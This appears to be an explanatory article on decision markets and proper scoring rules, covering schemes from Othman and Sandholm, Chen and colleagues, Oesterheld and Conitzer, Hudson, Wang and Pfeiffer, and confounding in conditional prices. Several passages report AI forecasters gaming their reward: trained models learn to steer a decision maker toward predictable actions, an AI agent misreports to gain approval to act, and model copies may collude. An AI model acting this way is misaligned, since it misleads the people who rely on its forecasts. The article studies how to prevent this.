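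In the solar and wind example, the honest trader gets nothing 90% of the time and otherwise wins or loses $667. Suppose the trader corrects solar honestly but puts wind just below 1/3, so that solar becomes the favourite. This lowers the expected payment only from $22.22 to $21.33. But the trader now wins or loses about $74 in most cases, and wins $98 or loses $169 if the company takes wind. The standard deviation, or how far payments typically fall from their average, drops from about $210 to $79. A cautious trader might give up 89 cents on average to reduce risk this way, and would be steering the company's choice to do it.

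Dividing the payments also does nothing about outside stakes. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* describes a case in which an AI agent's report is scored on every task, but the agent still has a reason to misreport because it gains if the report leads to approval to act.

The scheme also doesn't rule out bluffing by traders who plan to return. Chen and colleagues explain that, in a standard model, prices still eventually reflect all the traders' information, as they do in prediction markets, if each trader's information about one action is irrelevant to the other actions. The decision market then works like a set of separate prediction markets.

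News is often relevant to several actions. A trader who learns that electricity prices are about to fall knows something about both solar and wind. The trader might misreport on solar to mislead others about wind, then profit by correcting wind's price. Chen and Kash cite work by Dimitrov and Sami on traders who do this across two related prediction markets. The 2014 article leaves open when a decision market would gather all the traders' information in such cases.

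### Contracts in place of scores

Most traders are used to buying and selling contracts, but these are harder to design when the payment depends on a probability that nobody knows yet. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, propose a contract on each combination of action and outcome. A contract on B finishing on time pays only if the manager hires B and B is on time, and the payment is $1 divided by the probability B had of being hired.

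Suppose a trader buys this contract for 50 cents and believes that the manager has a 10% chance of hiring B and that B, if hired, has a 60% chance of being on time. The contract would pay $10, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 = 60 cents on average. The trader expects to make 10 cents, the same as in an ordinary prediction market. If the manager hires A, the trader gets no refund and loses the 50 cents. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that these contracts give traders the same expected profit as the divided scores.

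With the contracts, traders who only buy can never lose more than they have paid, so the sponsor doesn't have to collect further deposits. But the sponsor can't know in advance the most it could lose, even if the probabilities have a fixed minimum. A trader could buy 10,000 contracts on B being on time for just under $10,000. If the manager then hired B in a draw that gave B a 10% chance, and B was on time, the sponsor would owe $100,000.

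Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that an outside insurer could take on this risk. Buying one contract on each of B's two possible outcomes costs $1 and leaves the prices unchanged. The pair pays $10 if the manager hires B, which has a 10% chance of happening, and nothing otherwise. By buying enough of these pairs from an insurer, the sponsor can limit its loss to an amount known in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer accept that an insurer would probably charge for this. They support the design with proofs and a numerical example, but their paper includes no trial with traders.

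### Letting a few random decisions count

Another proposal is to let bets stand only when the decision is made at random. In the solar and wind example, the company could follow the prices 80% of the time and refund all bets. The other 20% of the time, it would choose between the projects by coin toss and let the bets on the chosen one stand. It would still choose the project the prices favoured 90% of the time.

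A trader can steer the choice only when the company follows the prices, and in that case every bet is void. So honesty is the best strategy even without dividing the payments by different probabilities. The honest trader expects to gain 0.022 points, while the trader who claims that wind has no chance expects to lose 0.010. Multiplying every payment by ten restores the honest trader's expected gain to 2/9. The company can announce this multiplier before trading starts, which simplifies contracts. Cautious traders also have no reason to steer the choice, because bets on each project stand 10% of the time whatever the prices are.

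A sponsor with many questions could make such tests very rare. It might open 1,000 markets, announce that it will pick one question at random and decide it by lottery, and refund the bets on the other 999. To keep the same incentive, it would have to multiply payments by at least 1,000. The sponsor knows it will owe these larger payments on exactly one question, whereas a sponsor with only one question would need a huge reserve, or an insurer, to cover a 0.1% chance of owing them. Traders also benefit because they can use the same deposit to back bets on all 1,000 questions.

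However, a person who knows about only one of the questions has a 99.9% chance of earning nothing. A prize 1,000 times larger makes up for this on average, but many people would not do careful research for such a small chance of being paid. Pooling questions on this scale remains a proposal.

### Choosing which studies to repeat

Random choice works well for deciding which scientific studies to replicate. Researchers can repeat only a small share of published studies, and repeating an unpromising one does little harm beyond wasting some money. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes forecasts made for SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that rated claims from about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Other teams planned to repeat only about 100 of the studies with newly collected data and about 150 with existing data.

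In the decision market that Liu and colleagues describe, bets pay only on the studies that researchers repeat, and the market divides the payments by each study's chance of selection. If every study has a 5% chance, winning bets pay 20 times as much. When all studies have an equal chance, prices don't affect the selection, so traders can't influence it by moving them. The larger payments only make up for the 95% of studies whose bets pay nothing.

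Liu and colleagues also proposed using the prices to direct replications toward doubtful claims, but the programme instead selected claims by stratified random sampling, drawing at random within separate groups of studies. The first round of markets covered 300 claims, and 218 active traders made 1,729 trades. Because replication results take about a year, the team also paid monthly prizes for survey forecasts, using a scoring method that doesn't need the results. It combined surveys and prediction markets again in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*.

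In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used market prices to choose most of the studies they would repeat. In November 2021, 162 social scientists made 4,412 trades on whether 41 published online experiments would replicate. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Each trader started with 100 tokens, worth $50.

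The payments followed the theory. The 24 studies chosen by price were certain to be repeated, so a correct contract on one of them paid one token. Each of the other 17 had a 2/17 chance of being repeated, so a correct contract on one of the two drawn paid 17/2, or 8.5 tokens. Contracts on the 15 studies left out paid nothing. A risk-averse trader therefore had some reason to prefer studies likely to finish near the top or bottom in price, because bets on those were sure to count.

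Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The prices carried some information, although Holzmeister and colleagues warn that 26 replications are too few for firm conclusions. The prices also correlated at 0.9 with the average forecasts in an unpaid survey taken beforehand, so a simple poll might have picked much the same studies at a lower cost. The experiment shows that researchers can run a decision market with full support and divided payments, and keep the promise to act on the draw. It had no comparison market with undivided payments, so it cannot show whether dividing them made the traders more honest.

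## Payment schemes that let the best action be taken every time

A decision maker who refuses to choose at random can instead change what the payments reward. In the simplest case, one expert recommends an action and forecasts its result. The decision maker follows the recommendation and pays the expert once the result is known. An ordinary reward for accuracy fails even here, because the expert's recommendation also determines which action's result will be observed.

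### Why a reward for accuracy favours predictable actions

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, compare two actions under the quadratic rule. The better action has m equally likely outcomes, so an honest forecast gives each a probability of 1/m. Whichever outcome occurs, this forecast scores 2/m − m(1/m²) = 1/m. The other action is certain to turn out badly, and an expert who recommends it and gives the bad outcome a probability of 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1. If m is ten, the expert earns ten times as much by recommending the bad action as by recommending the better one.

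The same thing happens with two outcomes. Suppose developer A has a 50% chance of finishing on time and developer B has a 5% chance. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.50 for A and 0.905 for B, so the expert recommends B, even though B will almost certainly be late.

Othman and Sandholm's rule for a single expert avoids this by treating success and failure differently. If the expert reports a chance of success p, the payment is 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails. An expert who believes the chance is q therefore expects

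q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The last term penalises misreporting, as in the ordinary quadratic rule. An honest expert therefore expects a payment of q², which rises with the action's chance of success. At $100 per point, an expert who thinks A has a 70% chance and B an 80% chance expects $49 from recommending A and $64 from recommending B. Recommending A and exaggerating its chance to 90% would lower the expected payment to $45.

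This rule pays half the ordinary quadratic score, plus half a point if the action succeeds or minus half a point if it fails. The quadratic score gives the expert a reason to forecast honestly, and the bonus for success is just large enough to outweigh the temptation to favor an action whose failure is easy to predict.

The expert has little reason to forecast carefully for actions that won't be taken. If the manager asks for forecasts of both developers and applies the max rule, the expert can report any chance of success below 80% for A without changing the payment. The manager learns whom to hire and how likely B is to succeed, but not how much better B is than A.

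Chen and Kash extend the rule to any number of outcomes. If U is the average value the expert forecasts and u is the value of the outcome that occurs, the payment is 2Uu − U². An honest expert therefore expects to earn U². The decision maker must set the scale so that no outcome has a negative value. Otherwise, an expected loss of 10 would earn the expert as much as an expected gain of 10.

The rule does not work in a market that subtracts the previous forecast's score, because traders can again profit by choosing which old forecast to beat. Chen and Kash consider paying each trader the full score for their own forecast instead. This costs more with every trader, so they suggest making the offer to perhaps one random trader an hour or a day. Even then, it works only if that trader expects the new forecast to determine the decision.

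They also point out that a trader who is sure the final prices will be right believes they can't influence the decision, and so has a reason to be honest under any ordinary strictly proper scoring rule. But someone trading just before the market closes has little reason to be sure that the final prices will be right.

### When an expert will recommend what the decision maker wants

Chen and colleagues (2014) ask when a scoring rule can lead an expert to recommend the action the decision maker would choose with the same knowledge. They call such a scoring rule a recommendation rule. Their answer depends on the bowl-shaped function g that underlies every proper scoring rule. For each forecast, g gives an honest expert's expected score, so the expert recommends the action whose forecast has the highest value of g.

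Under the quadratic rule, the expected payment for an honest forecast is lowest at a 50% chance of success and rises toward certainty on both sides, so the rule rewards certain failure. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the expected payment is q², where q is the chance of success, so it is lowest at certain failure and highest at certain success. More generally, the expected payment must be higher for one forecast than another whenever the decision maker prefers the first. Chen and colleagues prove that a recommendation rule exists if and only if some convex function ranks forecasts in the decision maker's order of preference, with a technical condition at the edges of the function's domain.

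Someone who wants the highest average profit always meets this condition, because average profit is a linear function of the probabilities and every linear function is convex. The matching payment is a percentage of the profit.

Other preferences fail the test. A council with one grant and two equally deserving towns might think it fairest to toss a coin, and so prefer an even chance of each town getting the grant to certainty about either. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so it cannot rank the coin toss above both towns. An expert paid by any scoring rule could therefore always do at least as well by naming one of the towns.

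Paying the expert a percentage of the profit gives them no reason to forecast accurately, because the payment depends only on the result. To elicit a forecast as well as a recommendation, the scheme must use a strictly convex function, one whose graph has no straight sections. Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly convex ranking function is enough, but leave open which preferences have one.

Their rules work with only one expert. Two experts with different evidence may recommend different actions, and the best action may be one that neither would recommend alone. Chen and colleagues say it is an open challenge to combine several experts' beliefs and divide the credit among them.

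### Only the average value

Oesterheld and Conitzer study a single expert advising a decision maker who wants the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average value. They show that a proper payment scheme can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what that action's expected utility is. It cannot also reward the expert for getting the spread of possible results right.

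Suppose solar is certain to earn $1 million, while wind is equally likely to earn nothing or $2 million. The company cares only about average profit, so it is indifferent between them. If the payment scheme gave the expert more for an honest forecast of one option, the expert would recommend that option even when its average profit was slightly lower. The expert must therefore expect the same payment for an honest forecast of either. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from extreme cases, the expert also loses nothing by replacing an honest forecast with another that has the same average profit.

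Knowing only the average is enough when there are two outcomes, because the average determines both probabilities. With more outcomes, the company cannot use the scheme to learn its risk of a very large loss.

Their theorem covers actions whose values may be arbitrarily close. If the decision maker instead knows a minimum gap between the actions' expected utilities, a small reward for accuracy is safe, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose the expert receives 1% of the profit, and the best project's average profit is at least $10,000 higher than any other's. Recommending a worse project then costs the expert at least $100 on average. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts of different projects differ by less than one point in expected score, so a bonus of $100 per point cannot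 make up for that loss. But if the true gap were only $1,000, the same bonus could outweigh the expert's $10 loss.

### Selling shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper scheme of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays $1 for every unit of value the decision maker obtains. Giving the expert some shares is enough to get a good recommendation. To learn the project's expected value too, the decision maker can offer more shares at a gradually rising price. The expert buys until the price reaches what they think a share is worth, so the price at which they stop is their estimate of the project's value.

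Othman and Sandholm's rule is an example of this. At $100 per point, it is equivalent to offering 200 shares that each pay $1 if the developer finishes on time, at prices that rise evenly from zero to $1. An expert who recommends B and believes B has an 80% chance of finishing on time buys 160 shares at an average of 40 cents, or $64 in total. The shares pay $160 if B is on time, for a profit of $96, and nothing if B is late, for a loss of $64. The formula gives the same payments for p = 0.8.

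Oesterheld and Conitzer's price list is the same for every action, so the expert can make the shares more valuable only by recommending a better action. In a decision market, some actions' contracts start out cheaper than others', so traders can profit by steering the choice.

Paying experts in shares is expensive when they only confirm what the decision maker already knows. An expert who confirms that B has an 80% chance expects to earn $64, while a trader who confirmed B's price in a market would earn nothing. An expert who discovers that a rejected candidate has an 80% chance expects the same $64, even though this discovery changes the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the number of shares in advance according to how useful each expert's information is likely to be.

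Shares also do not cancel an outside stake. The expert in the hiring example expects to lose only $15 by recommending A instead of B, so a $20 favour from A would be enough to change the advice. The decision maker can offer more shares or compensate the expert for giving up a preferred action. Chen and colleagues describe Craig Boutilier's rules for such compensation, which apply when the action does not affect the event being forecast.

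### Why nobody may profit from failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to several experts who start with the same beliefs and then receive different evidence. If an expert's evidence could support any conclusion about the actions, a truthful scheme must still pay that expert as if the expert held shares in the project. No expert may therefore sell shares short, since a short seller would profit if the project did badly.

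The trader in the solar and wind example stood to gain if solar made a loss, so they wanted the company to invest in it. A ban on short-selling removes that motive, but it also removes one way a market rewards traders for revealing bad news. An expert who learns that a popular project is in trouble can buy fewer shares but cannot bet against it.

Under one scheme that satisfies the ban, each expert reports their evidence and lists what they would recommend for every combination of evidence the others might have. The decision maker uses the reports to find the recommendation on each expert's list that applies, chooses among these by majority vote, and pays each expert in shares. If the others are honest, each expert does best by being honest too. But the lists soon become long. With three experts and ten possible findings each, every expert must consider 100 combinations of the other two's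 evidence.

### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Shares give experts an interest in the project's success. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) instead tries to make forecasters indifferent to which action the decision maker takes. Two or more forecasters report separately on every action. After the decision maker acts, each forecaster receives their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If the forecasts are equally good, an action with a more predictable outcome raises everyone's score equally, and nobody gains by steering the decision maker toward it.

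The decision maker also needs a way to handle disagreement. Hudson's main theorem uses an optimistic version of the max rule, which believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. In the hiring example, suppose both forecasters know that A has a 70% chance and B an 80% chance:

- One forecaster tries to get A hired by putting B at 60%. The rival honestly reports 80%, so the manager hires B. Under the quadratic rule, the honest rival expects to win 2(0.2)² = 0.08 points, or $8, from the liar.
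- One forecaster tries to get A hired by putting A at 90%. This works, but the rival's honest 70% is more accurate, and the rival again expects to win $8.

Hudson proves that these incentives lead to the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no forecaster could expect to gain by changing only their own. An honest forecaster can never expect to do worse than the others, whichever action the decision maker takes. Since the payments add up to zero, each forecaster can expect at least zero by being honest, so everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. This rules out equilibria where a worse action is chosen, because a forecaster could then expect to make money by reporting the truth. If someone got the worse action chosen by overstating its value, a rival could profit by reporting its true value. If someone understated the best action's value, a rival could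 profit by reporting the truth and getting that action chosen.

The forecasters must also report the true probabilities of all the outcomes of the best action, which paying them in shares does not ensure. Their forecasts for other actions need not be exact, but they cannot be wildly wrong. If one forecaster put A below 60%, the rival could gain by putting A just above 80%, because the manager would then hire A and the rival's forecast would be closer to the truth. So in equilibrium, the forecasts for A must lie between 60% and 80%.

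The theorem makes the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without it, forecasters can again have an incentive to lie. Suppose one forecaster knows the truth, but the rival sincerely reports 50% for A and 80% for B. If the informed forecaster is honest, the manager hires B, and neither forecaster wins anything because their forecasts for B are the same. If the informed forecaster instead puts A just above 80%, the manager hires A. That forecast is about 10 points too high, but the rival's is 20 points too low, so the informed forecaster expects to win about $6. The same lie is profitable in an ordinary decision market, where it exploits a wrong earlier price instead of a rival's mistake. Hudson names the case where forecasters have different information as the main theoretical question still to resolve.

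Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can guarantee the best action and an honest forecast of its results. A scoring rule is symmetric if relabelling the actions, outcomes or forecasters doesn't change it. The result doesn't apply to Othman and Sandholm's single-expert rule, which isn't symmetric because it treats success differently from failure.

Averaging the forecasts may seem more natural than believing the most optimistic one. It works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, but it can fail with three. Suppose all three lie, putting A at 70% and B at 10%. If one of them instead reported 0% for A and 100% for B, the averages would be 47% and 40%, so A would still be hired. Exposing the lie would take two forecasters acting together. Hudson shows that averaging works for larger groups if forecasters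 can change their reports together, or if the decision maker occasionally leaves one forecaster out of the average at random.

A decision maker who also wants honest forecasts of other actions can choose randomly among those that seem acceptable. This can leave out disastrous actions, which the random choice in Chen and colleagues' scheme must include. Hudson also describes searching a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing two halves of it, which takes ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

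### The experiment with trained models

Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences was more likely to choose an action if it valued the forecast outcomes more highly. Hudson trained the forecasting models with a logarithmic score, and the training accounted for how forecasts affected the choice of action, so a model could learn to steer the decision maker toward actions with predictable outcomes.

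Models trained on accuracy alone did learn this. They became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at the same point. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

Hudson created the rival forecasts either with an identical copy of the model or with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from the same model. In a second experiment, Hudson compared ways of retraining models that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as training in which the forecasts did not influence the choice. Competition using dropout reduced the steering faster and gave better final results. Changing the scoring rule, averaging the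 forecasts or using more than two forecasters made no major difference.

The success of the identical copies is not surprising, because their scores cancel and steering cannot bring any reward. Hudson notes that the training signals are nearly the same as when forecasts have no influence. The dropout results are more informative because the forecasts differ, although both still come from one model with the same training. The main experiments did not test the theorem's result that the decision maker can take the best action every time, because the decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen.

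### Simpler pairs, and rivals that cooperate

A decision maker with two experts can get much of this by giving them different jobs. One, the adviser, receives shares and recommends an action. The other, the forecaster, then predicts the results of that action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The forecaster cannot affect the recommendation, so the accuracy score gives it no reason to steer the decision, and the adviser gains nothing by recommending an action whose results are easy to predict. The two need not have the same information. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a similar example, in which one expert sometimes knows the best action and the other knows the likely results of every action.

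Hudson objects to shares because the decision maker must value outcomes, which is often difficult, and because some outcomes might change the decision maker's preferences or ability to report honestly. But to pay in shares, the decision maker only has to value the one outcome that occurs, whereas joint scoring requires them to compare forecasts of all the outcomes each action might have, which can be harder. Joint scoring has a clearer advantage for decision makers who care about more than the average result, such as a company that would give up some expected profit to avoid any serious risk of bankruptcy.

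Both arrangements can fail if the forecasters cooperate. Under joint scoring, the forecasters can't earn anything as a group, so they have no reason to conspire over the scores alone, but they might if both have an outside stake. Suppose both want A hired and agree to falsely put A at 70% and B at 10%. The manager hires A, and because their scores cancel, neither forecaster loses money by lying.

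Either could break the agreement by reporting B's true chance of 80%. The manager would then hire B, and whoever broke the agreement would expect to win 2(0.7)² = 0.98 points, or $98. So the agreement is fragile if they deal with each other only once and each gains less than $98 from A's appointment. It is more stable if they will meet again, can punish a breach or can share their gains afterward.

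Hudson suggests that differences in information matter less when both forecasts come from the same model. But copies of one model may also cooperate more easily, since each can predict the other's reasoning from its own. The experiment gave them nothing to gain from cooperating. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, accepts that under Hudson's conditions zero-sum competition can remove the incentive to steer, but still lists collusion as a problem designers must solve separately.

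### Forecasting a proxy

The schemes above pay forecasters only after the chosen action's result is known. In their 2023 paper on proxy forecasting, Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasters on evidence that exists before the decision. The score then doesn't depend on which action the decision maker takes, so forecasters cannot raise it by influencing the decision.

Suppose a manager has secretly given one of the two developers a trial task. A developer who would finish the real project on time passes the trial with probability 2/3, and one who would be late passes with probability 1/3. Traders forecast whether each developer would pass the trial instead of forecasting the project. They don't know which developer took it, so they have a reason to be honest about both. The manager pays the traders using an ordinary market scoring rule.

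Suppose a trader's evidence about A is as reliable as the trial, and A had a 50% chance of finishing on time before anyone had evidence. Favourable evidence raises that chance to 2/3, and A's chance of passing the trial to (2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/3) = 5/9. If a second trader also has favourable evidence, the chance of finishing on time becomes 80% and the chance of passing becomes 60%. The manager can recover the chance of finishing on time by multiplying the trial forecast by three and subtracting one. The manager then updates this chance using the trial's result. If A failed, it falls from 80% to 67%. The manager can then hire whichever developer has the better chance.

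The weak link between the trial and the project reduces the rewards. If A took the trial, the first trader expects to earn 2(5/9 − 1/2)² points, or about 62 cents at $100 per point. A direct forecast of the project would earn $5.56 if the manager were sure to hire A. The manager can offset this by multiplying the payments by nine, but that also increases traders' possible losses.

A decision maker without private evidence must get it from someone else. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of the profit for honestly reporting what they know, then scoring everyone else on how well they forecast that report. Alternatively, the decision maker can question two people and reward them for agreeing, a method called peer prediction. The payment formula uses their answers on earlier tasks to penalise them for always giving the same answer. The decision maker must prevent the people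 who supply the evidence from colluding with the forecasters.

The proxy's errors must also be independent of the forecasters' errors. If the trial favours confident talkers, traders can earn money by forecasting who talks confidently, even if confidence has nothing to do with finishing on time. A trader who knows that B is about to accept another job earns nothing for this useful information if it doesn't affect B's chance of passing the trial. Traders must also trust the manager to report the trial's result honestly, since they may have no way to check it.

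Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version in which the decision maker has private evidence, using two actions and three learning programs as forecasters. After about 5 million rounds, the decision maker chose about as well as a statistical model that had all the evidence. The simulation was designed to meet the independence condition, and they leave tests with people to future work.

The table compares the schemes. "Full forecast" means the probabilities of all the possible outcomes.

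| Scheme | What it elicits | From how many | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othman and Sandholm's rule | The best action and its chance of success | One expert | Subtracting an earlier forecast's score; a large enough outside stake |
| Recommendation rules (Chen and colleagues) | The best action, and for some preferences its full forecast | One expert | Preferences that no convex function can rank; experts who disagree |
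| Shares at rising prices (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | The best action and its expected value | One expert, or several with the same starting beliefs | Short-selling; a large enough outside stake |
| Shares plus a small accuracy bonus (Boeken and colleagues) | The best action and its full forecast | One expert | Actions closer in value than the decision maker assumed |
| An adviser with shares and a separate forecaster | The best action and its full forecast | Two experts | A deal between them; a forecaster who can influence the recommendation |
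| Joint scoring (Hudson) | The best action and its full forecast | Two or more forecasters | Different information; cooperation in pursuit of an outside stake |
| Proxy forecasting (Wang and Pfeiffer) | Forecasters' evidence about every action, as far as it bears on the proxy | Several forecasters, plus a source for the proxy | Errors shared with the proxy; leaks; collusion; a dishonest report of the proxy |

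## Why a conditional price can differ from the effect of the action

Even if every trader reports honestly, the prices can mislead the decision maker. A bet in a conditional market stands only if the decision maker takes the action, so an honest trader forecasts what happens when the action is taken. The decision maker wants to know what the action would cause. If the action is hiring candidate A, statisticians write the conditional probability that traders forecast as P(success | hire A) and the causal probability that the decision maker needs as P(success | do(hire A)). The "do" means that someone imposes the action from outside and changes nothing that came before it. The two probabilities can differ when something influences both the choice and the result.

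*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which every trader knows all the odds. Americans must choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and want to avoid a North Korean nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely possibilities, and in all of them the election's winner has no effect on whether North Korea attacks.

| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power and attacks | 1 | 1 |
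| Kim stays in power and does not attack | 1 | 1 |
| A rival overthrows Kim, and no attack follows | 1 | 2 |

If someone installed either candidate, the chance of an attack would be 2/7, or about 29%. But honest traders put it at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, because Bush's victories coincide more often with Kim's fall. Voters who relied on these prices would prefer Bush, even if electing Clinton made an attack slightly less likely.

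The example works only if traders set their prices before they learn Kim's fate. If they knew that Kim was still in power, they would put the chance of an attack at 1/2 under either candidate. Hanson had already listed this problem as "decision selection bias" in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*.

### When the decision maker knows more than the traders

Suppose a company's chair is thinking of firing the chief executive, and any replacement would add $5 to the share price. There is a 20% chance that the chair hates the chief executive enough to fire him and then wreck the company out of spite. Otherwise, there is only a 10% chance that the chair will fire him.

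| | Share price if he stays | Share price if the chair fires him |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chair (80% likely) | $100 | $105 |
| Spiteful chair (20% likely) | $40 | $45 |

Firing the chief executive would raise the average share price from $88 to $93. But honest traders forecast $100 if he stays, since only an ordinary chair would keep him, and about $62 if he is fired, since a spiteful chair would make most firings. These forecasts seem to show that keeping him adds about $38 to the share price, when it actually lowers the average price by $5.

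This example adds numbers to a story from the blogger Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). Dynomight explains that careful timing solves only part of the problem. If traders bet on the share price two years from now, given a firing next month, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing. But the chair's spite comes before both the firing and the fall, and can still cause both.

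Dynomight also found a real market with this ambiguity. Traders using play money put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the prices implied 5.4% if it did not. These prices were consistent with two explanations. The no-fly zone might have led to clashes that escalated, or declaring one might have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. Dynomight thought the first explanation was probably right.

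Readers face the same difficulty when they use ordinary prediction markets to estimate an effect. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) estimates that a candidate named Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. It compares movements in the party's price with movements in the price of a bet that he would drop out. This assumes that the news behind those movements mainly changed his chance of dropping out and did not otherwise affect the party's prospects. Conditional markets would directly show the party's chance of winning if he stayed and if he left, but traders would still have to consider what kind of news would make him leave.

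A decision maker can cause the same problem by choosing well. Suppose the shares will be worth $52 if the board fires the chief executive, and either $30 or $70, with equal probability, if it keeps him. The board will find out which before it decides. Traders forecast $52 if he goes and $70 if he stays, because the board will keep him only if it learns that the shares would be worth $70. The prices make keeping him look better, although on what anyone knows so far, the shares would be worth an average of $50 if he stayed, $2 less than if he were fired.

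Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* contains a more general version, in which the two possible share prices can lie anywhere within an oval. Hanson deliberately chose a worst case and reports that most other ovals don't reverse the ranking. This doesn't show how often the reversal occurs in real decisions.

Hanson's main remedy is to let people with the decision maker's information trade, or to publish that information. If board members trade on what they find out, the forecast for keeping the chief executive moves to $30 or $70 before the board decides, and the better choice then has the higher forecast. But the people with this information are also among the most likely to have an outside stake.

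Another possibility is to open a separate market for each state of the confounder, the factor that influences both the choice and the result. Traders could forecast the risk of an attack under each candidate, first with Kim in power and then with Kim overthrown. Anders_H doubts that this is practical, because ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each action, and people may disagree about what the confounders are.

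Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday* (2026), proposes a second layer of markets. In his example, economic growth will be three percentage points higher under the Democrats than under the Republicans, whether or not someone strikes oil. There is a 25% chance of an oil strike, which would raise growth under either party and give the Republicans a 90% chance of winning. Without oil, each party has an even chance of winning.

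| | Growth under Democrats | Growth under Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Oil | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Conditional prices today | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.4 points |
| Today's forecast of election-eve prices | 6.25% | 3.25% | 3 points |

Today's conditional prices understate the difference because a Republican victory suggests that someone has found oil. Alexander would therefore ask traders to forecast what the conditional prices will be on the day before the election, when everyone will know about the oil. Those prices will exist whoever wins, so nobody has to void these bets. Wang and Pfeiffer's proxy forecasts have the same advantage. Alexander acknowledges that the method fails if something sways voters before traders learn of it, such as economic improvements that people notice before they appear in the statistics.

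### When the prices make the choice

Anders_H thought a binding promise to follow the prices would solve the problem, because the decision maker's private knowledge could then no longer affect the choice. Dynomight replied that what other traders know can still affect the choice.

In Dynomight's first example, a blogger will consider a banned commenter's appeal only if a market puts the chance of reinstatement above 25%. The price is 30%, and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%. If the trader is right, others will probably sell too, the price will fall below 25%, and the blogger will void the bets. If the trader is wrong, the bets will probably stand. Pessimists therefore have little reason to sell, and the price stays too high.

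In 2025, Dynomight made the argument with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader may pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will raise its price and the contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will sell until its price falls below A's, and the trader will get a refund.

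Critics replied that this reasoning fails when a trader's own bid determines the choice. If a trader accidentally pushes a coin's price into the lead just before the close, that lead is not evidence that someone else has learned something good about the coin, so the trader should sell. On this view, actions unlikely to be chosen may have inflated prices, but nobody will push an action into first place without believing it is best. Dynomight accepted this for traders who know they will trade last, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final moment to trade.

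The reply is correct if no more news can arrive before the choice, but it can fail if news might arrive. Suppose there is an even chance that the organiser learns whether B always lands heads before choosing, and that B leads until then. In 200 such markets, the organiser learns this in 100. B always lands heads in 59 of those, and the organiser refunds the bets on it in the other 41. In the remaining 100, the organiser flips B without knowing, and it lands heads in 59. Bets on B therefore stand in 159 markets and win in 118, so a contract is worth 118/159 of a dollar, or about 74 cents. A trader who pushes B's price from just below 60 cents to just above it expects to make money, even though this bid puts B in the lead.

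| Chance that B's nature comes out before the choice | Value of a contract on B beforehand | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 cents | The organiser correctly flips A |
| One half | 74 cents | If no news comes, the organiser flips B, the worse coin |
| Certain | $1 | The news corrects the prices in time |

In the last row, only the early price levels are wrong, and the organiser makes the best choice. In the middle row, the ranking can be wrong too. With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be larger. If there is an even chance of news, the contract on a trick coin with only a 43% chance of always landing heads would still be worth slightly more than 60 cents, so the organiser could flip that coin instead of A.

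### The market that tested the coins

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money forecasting site Manifold, turned Dynomight's coins into a real market. The rules guaranteed that traders would learn what kind of coin B was 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed B's price up to 90%. Dynomight wrote that everyone knew A was more likely to land heads but still bid B's price far above A's. Another user opened derivative markets to try to close the gap, but it remained.

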